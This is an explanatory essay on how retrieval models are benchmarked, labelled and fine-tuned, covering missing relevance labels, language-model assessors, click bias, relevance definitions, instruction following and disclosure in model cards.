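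Hugging Face suggests that a large drop in score from RTEB's public sets to its private ones is a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model has learned the tests rather than the task. ZeroEntropy, a vendor of retrieval models, treats a drop of 15 or more points from MTEB to a private collection as a sign of contamination. Either drop could have another cause. Seven of RTEB's 13 original private sets were in German, French or Japanese, compared with three of its 20 public sets, plus one that was multilingual. A retriever that is weak outside English would score lower on the private sets even if it had never seen any of the tests. Comparing only the English sets would partly solve this.

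In late November 2026, MTEB's leaderboard for *RTEB Multilingual*, which covered 30 tasks in 22 languages, did not show private results. The maintainers had temporarily removed the "Private" column, according to a note on the leaderboard, so developers choosing a retriever at that time could not see the scores meant to expose overfitting.

None of these benchmarks measures whether a retriever favours some viewpoints or kinds of source. Nvidia answers "None" on the form that accompanies its model, both for bias metrics and for steps to counter unwanted bias.

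### When the better passage has no label

A test can penalise a retriever for finding a good passage that nobody judged. Suppose the overview is the only passage labelled relevant to "does raising the minimum wage cost jobs", although the study that found few job losses answers the question better. Retriever A ranks the study first and the overview second. Retriever B ranks the overview first, followed by nine irrelevant passages.

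| Passages labelled relevant | Score | Retriever A | Retriever B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview only | Reciprocal rank | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Overview only | nDCG@10 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Overview and study | Reciprocal rank | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overview and study | nDCG@10 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

With the missing label, B looks perfect and A looks mediocre. Adding it reverses their order on nDCG@10, though neither retriever has changed.

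Many test collections are particularly likely to underrate newer retrievers, because assessors judge only the passages that a set of existing systems ranked highly. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, explain that a later system may retrieve good passages outside that set, and that these are usually counted as irrelevant. Researchers can instead leave unjudged passages out of the calculation, but this still does not make the comparison between old and new systems fair.

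### Finding missing labels by debate

*Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces DREAM, a method for finding such passages on a large scale. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debate each passage, one starting from the position that it is relevant and the other from the position that it is not. Both receive the query and one or more reference answers. Each copy quotes evidence from the passage, criticises the other's argument and gives a new verdict. If they agree within two rounds, their verdict becomes the label. Otherwise, three crowd workers read the debate and vote.

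The researchers tested DREAM on 700 query-passage pairs that graduate-level specialists had labelled. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of relevant passages that a method accepts and the share of irrelevant passages that it rejects. For the automatic methods, the table includes only the pairs that the models settled without human help.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Pairs passed to people |
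|---|---|---|
| One model | 73.9% | 0% |
| One model that passes on uncertain cases | 82.1% | 3.5% |
| The same method, passing on more cases | 96.3% | 50% |
| Two models in debate (DREAM) | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Three crowd workers, majority vote | 93.8% | 100% |

The single model accepted about half of the irrelevant passages, while the debating pair accepted 8%. When crowd workers decided the remaining cases, DREAM was 95.1% accurate across all 700 pairs.

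Balanced accuracy hides how many of the accepted passages are wrong, because irrelevant passages are more common. The specialists labelled 212 pairs relevant and 488 irrelevant. At its error rates, DREAM would accept about 209 of the relevant pairs and 40 of the irrelevant ones, so roughly one in six of its "relevant" labels would be wrong. The specialists' labels may not be fully independent, because the specialists read a smaller Llama model's arguments for and against each passage.

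The choice of model also affects how many missing passages turn up. When Ban and colleagues used two copies of Qwen 2.5 72B instead, the pair accepted only 83% of the relevant passages, compared with 98% for Llama, but rejected slightly more of the irrelevant ones. More debate did not help, as about 96% of early agreements held over five rounds and the share of wrong agreements stayed between 4% and 5%.

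### What changed in BRIDGE

Ban and colleagues then used DREAM to build BRIDGE, a corrected benchmark with 3,657 queries from MS MARCO, Natural Questions and five sets based on Stack Exchange. They collected the top ten passages for each query from each of 25 retrieval systems, which produced 296,053 query-passage pairs. They removed the pairs that three language models all considered irrelevant, which left 116,622 for DREAM. The debating models settled all but 4,056 of these, and crowd workers settled the rest for about $506.

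The original datasets had 6,976 passages labeled relevant to these queries, and DREAM added 29,824, raising the average per query from about two to ten. Even if one in six of the additions is wrong, the original labels missed most of the relevant passages that these systems could find.

On average, 17% of the passages in a system's top ten were relevant but unlabeled in the original data. On the MS MARCO dataset, the figure was 36%. Among retrieval systems, it ranged from 6.5% for Contriever to 22.3% for MuGI, which uses a language model to expand the query before a BM25 search.

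The new labels changed the position of 20 of the 25 systems in a ranking by Hit@10, the share of queries with at least one relevant passage in the top ten. MuGI and the retriever SPLADE rose, while ANCE and SBERT fell. BM25's score increased from 0.42 to 0.65, and the dense retriever Arctic's increased from 0.76 to 0.87. Arctic still led, but its advantage over BM25 shrank from 0.34 to 0.22.

As Ban and colleagues added systems to the pool, each new one contributed fewer unlabelled passages, and the last ones contributed almost none. They conclude that BRIDGE can compare future retrievers fairly. This is probably true for retrievers similar to the 25 in the pool, but the newest of those are from 2024, and a retriever from 2026 might find good passages that they all missed.

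BRIDGE also brought retrieval scores closer to answer quality. Agreement between the two is the share of queries on which retrieval and the answer either both succeeded or both failed. Retrieval succeeded if a relevant passage was in the top ten, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer succeeded.

Suppose a system handles ten questions. Retrieval and answer both succeed on six and both fail on one. On two others, the answer is right although retrieval was scored as a failure, and on the last, the answer is wrong although retrieval succeeded. The agreement between retrieval and answer scores is 0.7. If the two retrieval failures turn out to be due to missing labels, it rises to 0.9.

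With Llama 3.1 8B answering from each retriever's passages, the real figure rose from 0.70 to 0.84 across the seven datasets, and from 0.59 to 0.88 on MS MARCO. With those labels missing, a developer might have concluded that the language model was answering from memory when the retriever had given it a good passage. But some of the improvement follows from the definition of relevance, because a passage that supports the expected answer is also likely to help a model give that answer.

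The same definition limits BRIDGE on contested questions. DREAM's instructions forbid the models to question whether a reference answer is correct, so a one-sided answer would add labels only for that side, as with *ARHN*'s relabelling.

### The case for language-model assessors

Cost is the plainest argument for replacing human judges with models. Ban and colleagues put the price of a label from crowd workers at ten cents, so labelling all 116,622 pairs this way would have cost about $11,700. DREAM costs about 0.05 cents a label, which came to $55, plus $506 for crowd workers. At that price, researchers can judge most of what a retriever returns instead of assuming that unjudged passages are irrelevant.

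Labels from models can also rank retrieval systems much as people's labels do, even when the two disagree about individual documents. Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, tested Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe AI presented in September 2026. Jev chooses from a set of options rather than writing text, which makes it cheap to run. On four Brazilian collections, its grade exactly matched the existing label for 53% to 65% of documents. Yet on two collections that experts had labelled, the system rankings from Jev's and the experts' labels had a Kendall's tau of 0.90 to 0.93.

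### Why critics still want people

Ian Soboroff titled his paper *Don't use LLMs to make relevance judgments*, and Clarke and Dietz likewise argue that models still cannot replace human assessors. Ban and colleagues cite both papers for the objection that models are overconfident and miss nuances of context. DREAM addresses part of this objection but still uses people for the difficult cases.

Model labels also do not preserve rankings for every measure or query. Fernandes and Pereira describe a large comparison in which rankings based on model and reference labels agreed well over all topics but less well on individual ones. They also cite an earlier Brazilian study in which model labels preserved the ranking for nDCG@10 but not for a simpler measure, the share of relevant documents in the top ten. Models can also be consistently generous or narrow in what they label relevant, as their labels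 for the TREC questions showed.

Testing a retriever against a model's labels also cannot show that the retriever is better than the model at identifying relevant passages. If the retriever ranks a relevant passage first but the model labelled it irrelevant, the test counts the ranking as a mistake.

The most serious problem is circularity, where a system scores well because it agrees with the model that grades it. Gienapp and colleagues point out that any language model that can grade passages can also rank them. Suppose people would prefer passage X, but a model scores Y higher. A system that uses this model as its reranker puts Y first and X second. If the same model also labels the test, that system gets a reciprocal rank of 1, while a system that puts X first and Y second gets 0.5. If people labeled the test instead, the scores would be reversed.

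A weaker form of this problem can occur when the models are related but not identical. Nvidia used models from the Qwen, Gemma, gpt-oss and Nemotron families to write training examples for its retriever. If a Qwen model then labelled the test data, the retriever might score higher because it had learned to match Qwen models' relevance judgments. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be for Nvidia's retriever.

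BRIDGE may include some of the same effect. The three systems that used a language model to rewrite the query had the highest shares of unlabelled passages that DREAM judged relevant. These systems may have found better passages, or passages that language models tend to rate highly. Checking DREAM's accuracy separately for each system would help distinguish these explanations.

Fernandes and Pereira tested Jev as a reranker on a collection of web passages, where it raised BM25's nDCG@10 from 0.333 to 0.633. They did not score Jev against its own labels, which would have been directly circular. But another language model had produced the collection's labels, so the increase measures agreement between two models and is only indirect evidence of a benefit to readers.

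Gienapp and colleagues propose a way to extend a person's relevance judgments without replacing them with a general-purpose model's. For each query, they train a small add-on to an existing reranker, monoT5, on a single assessor's labels, then use it to label the passages that the assessor never saw. The resulting system rankings correlated above 0.94 with those from the full human labels, and 128 judgments per query were enough to improve on treating unjudged passages as irrelevant. Each add-on works for only one query, so it can't be used as a general reranker.

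This keeps the assessor's reading of the query, but some older influences remain because monoT5 was trained on MS MARCO. It is also impractical for benchmarks with only one or two labels per query.

### Scoring the passages or the answer

Developers can skip relevance labels and score the assistant's final answer instead. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* that there is no agreed standard for doing this. One approach measures how similar the answer is to a reference answer, and another has a person or a model judge it.

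The researchers tested these approaches with 301 questions from a 2024 TREC evaluation of RAG. For each question, people and GPT-4o wrote responses from the same 20 passages. Crowd workers then compared pairs of responses to 65 of the questions, judging, for example, which covered more aspects of the topic and which explained more clearly how different views fit together. These comparisons were more reliable for their cost than GPT-4o's comparisons, ratings of single responses or automatic comparison with human-written references. Each comparison cost about six cents, so a final verdict based on five workers cost about 30 cents.

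A system can give good answers even when retrieval is poor, because the language model may be able to answer without the retrieved passages, or an agent may search again until it finds what the retriever first missed. An answer can also omit information that the retriever did find. The human writers reported leaving out some of the supplied passages in 60% of their responses, regardless of how good the passages were.

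All the responses to a question came from the same 20 passages, so the judges, like ordinary users, could hardly notice a study the retriever had missed. The researchers also left out factual accuracy, because judging it requires checking the sources in detail.

Scores based on labels can show that the retriever missed a labelled study, but not whether the language model would have used it. Each passage is usually judged separately, so five passages that repeat one study can score as well as five that report different evidence. A developer needs both kinds of score and a record of which passages the model received.

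### An audit of a retriever's preferences

Even with both kinds of score, an average can hide a preference. Kim and colleagues reversed the direction in which a retriever's results leaned, and its benchmark score changed little. A more revealing audit would have three parts, and existing research supplies most of the methods.

**Findability by group.** The auditor collects documents that answer the same neutrally worded questions but differ in type, language or viewpoint, and calculates the average findability of each group:

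gap = F̄(group A) − F̄(group B)

If studies that found job losses scored 0.70 on average and equally relevant studies that found few job losses scored 0.45, the gap would be 0.25. The auditor would have to match the documents on length, quality and detail so that the gap does not merely reflect better writing.

Researchers have done much of this part, but in separate studies. Valentini and colleagues measured findability for documents with high and low relevance priors, and Jang and colleagues compared versions of the same passage in different languages. Chen and Choi measured whether the top results covered every viewpoint, not how easily a retriever finds documents on each side. None of these studies compared all three kinds of group using the same retrievers and documents.

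An auditor can have people with different needs label the same passages, then report the retriever's score for each group instead of merging the labels. A retriever might have an nDCG@10 of 0.80 under the labels of students who want an overview and 0.60 under those of legislators' aides who want the original studies. Reporting only the average of 0.70 would hide that the retriever serves the aides less well.

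Voorhees and, later, Parry and colleagues scored systems under different assessors' labels, mainly to see whether the ranking of systems changed. They did not recruit groups with different needs. An auditor would also need several people in each group to separate a shared need from individual disagreement, since even an ordering based on people's own grades scored only 0.81 against TREC's labels. Gienapp and colleagues' classifiers could then extend each assessor's labels to more passages, but nobody has yet used them to compare groups.

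**Answers after a swap.** The auditor keeps the language model, instructions and document collection fixed and replaces only the retriever. Because a language model can answer differently each time, the comparison needs a baseline:

effect = P(conclusion differs with another retriever) − P(conclusion differs with the same retriever)

If the conclusion changed in 18% of cases when the auditor swapped retrievers and in 5% when the auditor repeated the run with the same one, the retriever would account for about 13 percentage points. The auditor should also read the passages behind each change, because one retriever may have found better evidence rather than evidence for the other side.

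Ban and colleagues ran one answering model with 25 retrievers, and *BrowseComp-Plus* did the same for agents with a smaller choice of retrievers. Both measured accuracy on questions with known answers. Kim and colleagues measured political lean, but used retrievers they had deliberately trained to lean. The missing experiment would swap ordinary retrievers, such as Nvidia's and Jina's, on contested questions with good evidence on more than one side.

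## Fine-tuning a retriever on a chosen definition of relevance

An organisation can train a general-purpose retriever further on its own documents, using new examples of what counts as relevant. For example, a legislature's research office might want an assistant that answers aides' questions using the several thousand economic studies it holds. To train the retriever, the office needs questions paired with relevant studies. These pairs could come from its own economists, from aides' clicks on an existing search page, or from a language model that writes questions for each study.

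| Source of labels | Whose judgment the labels record | Whose judgment they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | The economists', about the studies they opened | Aides who need something simpler |
| Clicks | Current users', about the results the search page showed them | Aides who gave up on the search page |
| Generated questions | The language model's and its prompt writer's | The aides who will use the assistant |

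### What clicks record

Clicks are easy to collect because users produce them anyway. *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (2023) explains that developers can also derive labels from other behaviour, such as rewording a query after poor results. But according to *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, moving a result up the page brings it more clicks even if it is irrelevant. If the office's search page has always listed the job-loss study first, that study will have collected extra clicks, and a retriever trained on them will tend to keep it first.

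Developers can instead treat a click as a comparison between results. An aide who skips the first two results and clicks the third probably found the third more relevant. But every such comparison favours a lower result over a higher one, so a retriever could satisfy them all by reversing the old ranking. The paper's remedy is to slightly randomise the order of the results.

Later methods try to correct clicks for the effect of position. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) tested them on Baidu's dataset, the largest public collection with both clicks and expert labels, and found no clear improvement from the standard corrections. Every ranker trained on clicks did worse than BM25 when measured against the experts' labels, even when BM25's score was one of its inputs. Baidu's users may have wanted something different from what its experts valued, so the clicks were not necessarily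 wrong.

### A written definition for each question

Experts cannot read everything, and they rarely write down what they are looking for. In *DIRAS*, Ni, Schimanski and colleagues (2025) tried to solve both problems by training a small language model to label passages according to a written definition of relevance. They worked with companies' climate reports, which analysts search for answers to questions such as whether a company defines climate change adaptation.

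GPT-4 first drafted a definition for each question, explaining what the question means and listing examples of useful information. An expert in climate reporting thought the drafts showed a good understanding of the field. GPT-4 then read sample passages with the question and its definition, decided whether each passage was helpful, and rated its confidence. The researchers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters to reproduce these decisions, and a version of Llama 3 8B performed best.

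On 660 passages that people had labelled under the same kind of definition, the fine-tuned retriever had a combined ranking score of 89.2 out of 100, compared with 88.5 for GPT-4 and 69.4 for the better of two OpenAI embedding models. The test measures how well a model applies a definition, but not whether the definition suits the people asking the questions.

Adding the definition raised GPT-4's F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly accepted passages, only from 84.1 to 86.3 on yes-or-no labels. It helped more with recognising partially relevant passages, where the score rose from 39.3 to 54.0. People also found these passages hard to identify. Two assessors agreed fairly well about whether passages were relevant (Cohen's kappa 0.68) but barely agreed about which were partially relevant (0.13).

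### When the model overruled the experts

Ni and colleagues then applied their model to ClimRetrieve, a dataset that records how analysts searched full climate reports. The analysts had marked 595 of its roughly 43,000 question-passage pairs as relevant, and the rest counted as irrelevant by default. The model relabelled all the pairs, and a person rechecked 200 cases in which its label differed from the original. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the researchers report.

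| Original label | Model's confidence | Cases rechecked | Person agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant by default | Above 0.95 | 69 | 63 (91%) |
| Irrelevant by default | 0.95 or below | 33 | 16 (48%) |
| Marked relevant | Above 0.95 | 55 | 43 (78%) |
| Marked relevant | 0.95 or below | 43 | 12 (28%) |

The analysts had overlooked relevant material, and the model was good at finding it when its confidence was high. When its confidence was lower, the original labels were more reliable, especially when an analyst had marked the passage. The sample does not show how much the analysts missed in total.

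The analysts were less clearly mistaken about the passages that the model rejected. One question was whether a company's environmental targets refer to external goals for climate change adaptation. An analyst had marked as relevant a Microsoft passage about helping to build "the enabling societal conditions" for a net-zero economy. The definition called for references to outside commitments, such as international agreements, national policies or recognised standards, and the model rejected the passage because it names none.

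Ni and colleagues accept that the analysts may have been consistent with their own idea of relevance. In cases like this one, the model corrected the analyst for departing from a definition the analyst had not been using. GPT-4 had drafted that definition and was also used to train the model to apply it. The strict definition would suit an auditor checking whether a target is tied to a treaty, while an investor judging a company's intentions might prefer the analyst's broader one.

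Writing the definition down lets other people read it, object to it and change it, though it doesn't settle which reading is better. The researchers tried one such change. They showed GPT-4 passages that the analysts had rated highly and had it write new definitions. The model's ranking then matched the analysts' labels better, and mean average precision, which measures how near the top the relevant passages rank, rose from 28.7 to 32.7. Some of that gain was to be expected, because the examples and the test both came from the analysts' labels.

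For the minimum-wage question, the research office might define relevant passages as "estimates of the effect on employment, whatever their direction", which would include both studies. If the definition were "evidence that minimum wages reduce employment", only one would qualify, and a model that applied it correctly would label the other irrelevant even if an economist had marked it relevant.

### Adapting to questions nobody asked

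An organisation without expert labels or click data can have a language model write the queries. *CustomIR* (Paull, 2025) did this for 10,077 Enron emails and 1,678 workplace messages from Slack. GPT-4o wrote queries in several styles for each text, BM25 found similar texts to serve as hard negatives, and a language model removed those it judged relevant. These false negatives made up 32% of the candidates for the emails and 20% for the messages.

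After this training, the share of relevant texts that the smallest Qwen3 Embedding model found in its top ten rose from 55.0% to 56.6% for the emails and from 71.0% to 73.1% for the messages. On the messages, it slightly outperformed a model nearly seven times its size. But GPT-4o also generated the test queries, so the gains show a better match to GPT-4o's simulation of what employees ask. Paull warns that biases in the language model or its assigned styles could systematically affect retrieval, and that real queries will change over time.

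A more recent system, SYNTRA, also writes its own definition of relevance (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks*). It starts with a collection and typically five queries, each with a relevant document. A language model infers from these what users want, drafts instructions for writing queries and labelling documents, tries them on a small sample, and revises them. Another model then uses the final instructions to produce training data in bulk. A person typically spends up to ten minutes per task, mostly reviewing the definition.

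A small retriever trained on SYNTRA's data beat the same model trained on MS MARCO in all 23 comparisons. The nDCG@10 score rose by 32% for Chinese legal cases and 36% for scientific papers. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a strong retriever, improved less, by 1.1% to 4.6% on three tasks with no labelled training data.

One revision to the instructions reversed a document's label. A user had asked whether paying extra on a mortgage would let them postpone later payments, and the document explained why it would not. Under the first instructions, the model labelled the document a hard negative because it did not help the user carry out the plan. Under the revised instructions, it counted as relevant because it answered the question. SYNTRA detected the error only because the document was among the examples people had already marked as relevant. Those examples include no irrelevant documents, so the system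 has to infer what to reject.

Lyu and colleagues also compared the automatic revisions with revisions guided by a person. Retrievers trained with the automatic revisions did better on four of six tasks and about as well on a fifth, while the person's revisions led to better results on finding mathematical theorems. That person was one of the researchers, so the comparison does not show that the system can replace specialists in law or medicine.

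Both papers' main results give average retrieval scores, but not whether training made some documents, such as short messages or dissenting studies, harder to find. SYNTRA skips documents that closely resemble one it has already chosen as a source of queries. This avoids repetition, but a study could get no queries of its own because it resembles another study with the opposite result. Measuring how easily the retriever finds documents before and after training would show whether this matters.

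### Giving the retriever an instruction

A developer can state the definition when the query arrives instead of retraining the model. In Qwen3 Embedding, Zhang and colleagues put an instruction before the query and embed the two together. The documents' embeddings stay the same, so the research office could use one instruction for aides and another for economists without re-embedding its collection.

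Early instructions only described the task, such as finding a passage that answers a question. Newer tests, according to *Every Clause Counts* (2026), check whether an instruction changes what counts as relevant to a particular query. A common measure is p-MRR, which compares a document's rank under an instruction that makes it relevant (R) with its rank under one that does not (R′):

p-MRR = 1 − R/R′ if R ≤ R′, and R′/R − 1 if R > R′

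If a study ranks 2nd when the instruction makes it relevant and 8th when the instruction does not, the score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A retriever scores 0 if its rankings don't change with the instruction, and below 0 if it moves documents the wrong way. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Maheshwari, Mysore and Zamani (2026), in *Can Instructed Retrieval Models Really Support Exploration?*, applied this measure to the task of finding scientific papers similar to a given one in background, method or results. Rankings based on experts' judgments scored 25.3. The instruction-aware retriever GritLM scored 2.0, GPT-4o 1.0 and Llama 3 70B 4.4. (The paper's printed formula inverts the fraction in the first case, which would take the score outside its stated range.)

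GritLM and GPT-4o ranked relevant papers best overall, but a good ranking score did not mean that a model followed instructions. GritLM's ranking score was almost the same with a generic instruction as with a specific one (42.1 against 42.4). The newer Qwen3-Embedding-8B also scored only 10.1 on following instructions in Alibaba's own tests.

### Which instructions work

In *When Direction Matters*, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested more recent retrievers on a simpler task. Each retriever had to rank two documents for one query and reverse their order when the instruction changed. It succeeded only if it ranked the right document first under every version of the instruction. The table gives the average success rate of seven retrievers on texts built from templates and on more natural texts, with examples adapted to the topic of the minimum wage.

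| Change in the instruction | Example | Template texts | Natural texts | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visible feature | Evidence from restaurants, or from factories | 98.6% | 94.3% | 25% |
| What to include and exclude | Restaurants but not factories, or the reverse | 92.3% | 67.9% | 6% |
| The direction of a relation | How minimum wages affect jobs, or how the job market affects minimum wages | 1.5% | 8.4% | 6% |

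The retrievers followed an instruction well when distinctive words pointed to the right document, but almost never when the same words described the opposite relation. Wu and Zhang explain the failure by splitting the difference between the two documents' scores into two parts. Let p be the retriever's fixed preference for document A over document B, and r the effect of the instruction. A's lead over B is then

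p + r when the instruction calls for A, and p − r when it calls for B

The retriever ranks both cases correctly only if r, the shift caused by the instruction, is larger than the size of p, its existing preference. If p is 0.06 and r is 0.02, A leads by 0.08 in one case and 0.04 in the other, so it ranks first in both. In most failures, the instruction moved the scores in the right direction but not far enough to overcome the preference. An instruction therefore works against the retriever's existing preference but does not replace it.

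Rerankers did better, with the larger of two Qwen3 rerankers succeeding on 47% of the natural texts about relations. Extra training also taught retrievers to recognise the direction of a relation, and the larger model did this better on relations it had not seen in training.

### Exclusion and negation

A retriever can pass the include-and-exclude test and still give an assistant unwanted documents. Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, tested four embedding models on 3,452 queries, such as a request for the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport". The wanted document reached the top five for about 94% of queries, but the excluded document also reached it for 73% to 89%. A retriever passes a two-document test if it ranks the wanted document first, but an assistant that reads five passages will still receive the excluded document if it ranks second.

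Naming something in order to exclude it brings the query closer to documents about it. E-SENS uses a language model to pull out the excluded part of the query, then subtracts a document's similarity to that part:

S(d) = s(d, q) − β · s(d, q_excluded)

Here s is similarity, and β sets the size of the penalty. At β = 0.3, the excluded document reached the top five for only 39% to 54% of queries, while the wanted one did so for at least 93%. Raising β to 1 removed almost all the excluded documents but also many wanted ones. The method can penalise a good document that mentions the excluded subject in passing. An aide who asked for minimum wage studies other than the one by Cengiz and colleagues could miss the paper by Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, because it criticises that study.

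Negation inside documents causes similar trouble. *NevIR* (2023) introduced pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, each with its own query. Most models did no better than guessing. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models. Language models that reorder a whole list of documents did best but still fell short of people. Only these models and ordinary rerankers did reasonably well on both negation and exclusion, and training on one of the two problems did not reliably help with the other. A dense retriever may therefore struggle to distinguish "the increase reduced employment" from "the increase did not reduce employment".

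*NevIR* adds that people tend to avoid negation in web searches, perhaps because they have learned that it does not work. If so, a developer who trains a retriever on search logs will find few queries with negation and may wrongly conclude that nobody needs them.

### Should developers correct a lean on purpose?

Kim, Springer and colleagues showed that a developer can balance a language model's political answers by training a retriever with the opposite political bias. Whether developers should do this is open to dispute.

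The argument for choosing a definition begins with the preferences that training data already gives retrievers. A developer who doesn't fine-tune a retriever keeps the preferences it happened to get from Bing's ranker, MS MARCO's assessors and later models. Even if the retriever had none, the language model's own preferences would still reach the user. On this view, preferences that someone has chosen and stated are better than accidental ones, because other people can examine and dispute them.

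Opponents object that training a retriever to offset a political lean steers users without their knowledge. Someone who asks about the minimum wage expects passages that help answer the question, but the retriever favours passages that shift the answer. Because the citations are accurate, the user has no reason to suspect this. The same method could push answers towards the developer's own views. Even a well-meaning developer has to decide what counts as balanced, and equal numbers of liberal and conservative answers may be a poor target when the evidence favours one side.

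The offset needed also depends on the language model. Suppose a developer tuned the retriever to balance Mistral 7B's political answers and later switched to Llama 405B, which follows its retriever more closely. Based on figures from Kim, Springer and colleagues, the switch would unintentionally make the answers lean conservative by about 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1.

Every retriever has some lean, so leaving one alone is also a choice, but that does not justify every deliberate change. If the definition of relevance accepts employment estimates in either direction, a reader can check whether a passage meets it. If the retriever is instead given a hidden lean to offset the language model's, the reason for including a passage depends on which model will read it. When both sides have good evidence, supplying studies from both is a better correction because users can see them in the citations.

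The setting also matters, because staff at a restaurant association may know and accept that their internal assistant favours material on labour costs, while members of the public using a general assistant have not agreed to anything similar.

### What model cards disclose

A deliberate lean toward one definition of relevance has an advantage over an accidental one only if developers disclose it. The usual place to do so is the model card, which developers publish with a model. In the card for its small retriever Nemotron-3-Embed-1B, Nvidia (2026) describes more than 8.5 million training examples in 161 dataset files. It names the language models that generated data and four datasets that supplied starting material. It also discloses that it made the model by shrinking and distilling a larger one, which helps outsiders trace indirect influences.

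The card lists the labelling method as "Hybrid: Human, Automated, Synthetic". It does not identify the human assessors or give the definition of relevance they used. A developer at the research office could learn from the card which language models contributed, but not whether anyone labelled passages with a legislator's aide in mind.

A more useful card would include the assessors' instructions, describe who the assessors were, and report which kinds of document became easier or harder to find after training. But few people who use an assistant will read the card for one of its components, so the assistant could instead show the definition of relevance behind each answer, with links to passages that ranked just too low to be used. If the retriever takes written instructions, the assistant could display the one that defines relevance. Retrievers follow some instructions weakly, though, so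 the displayed instruction could describe what the developer wanted rather than what the retriever did. The developer would need to test the rankings against it before showing it to users.
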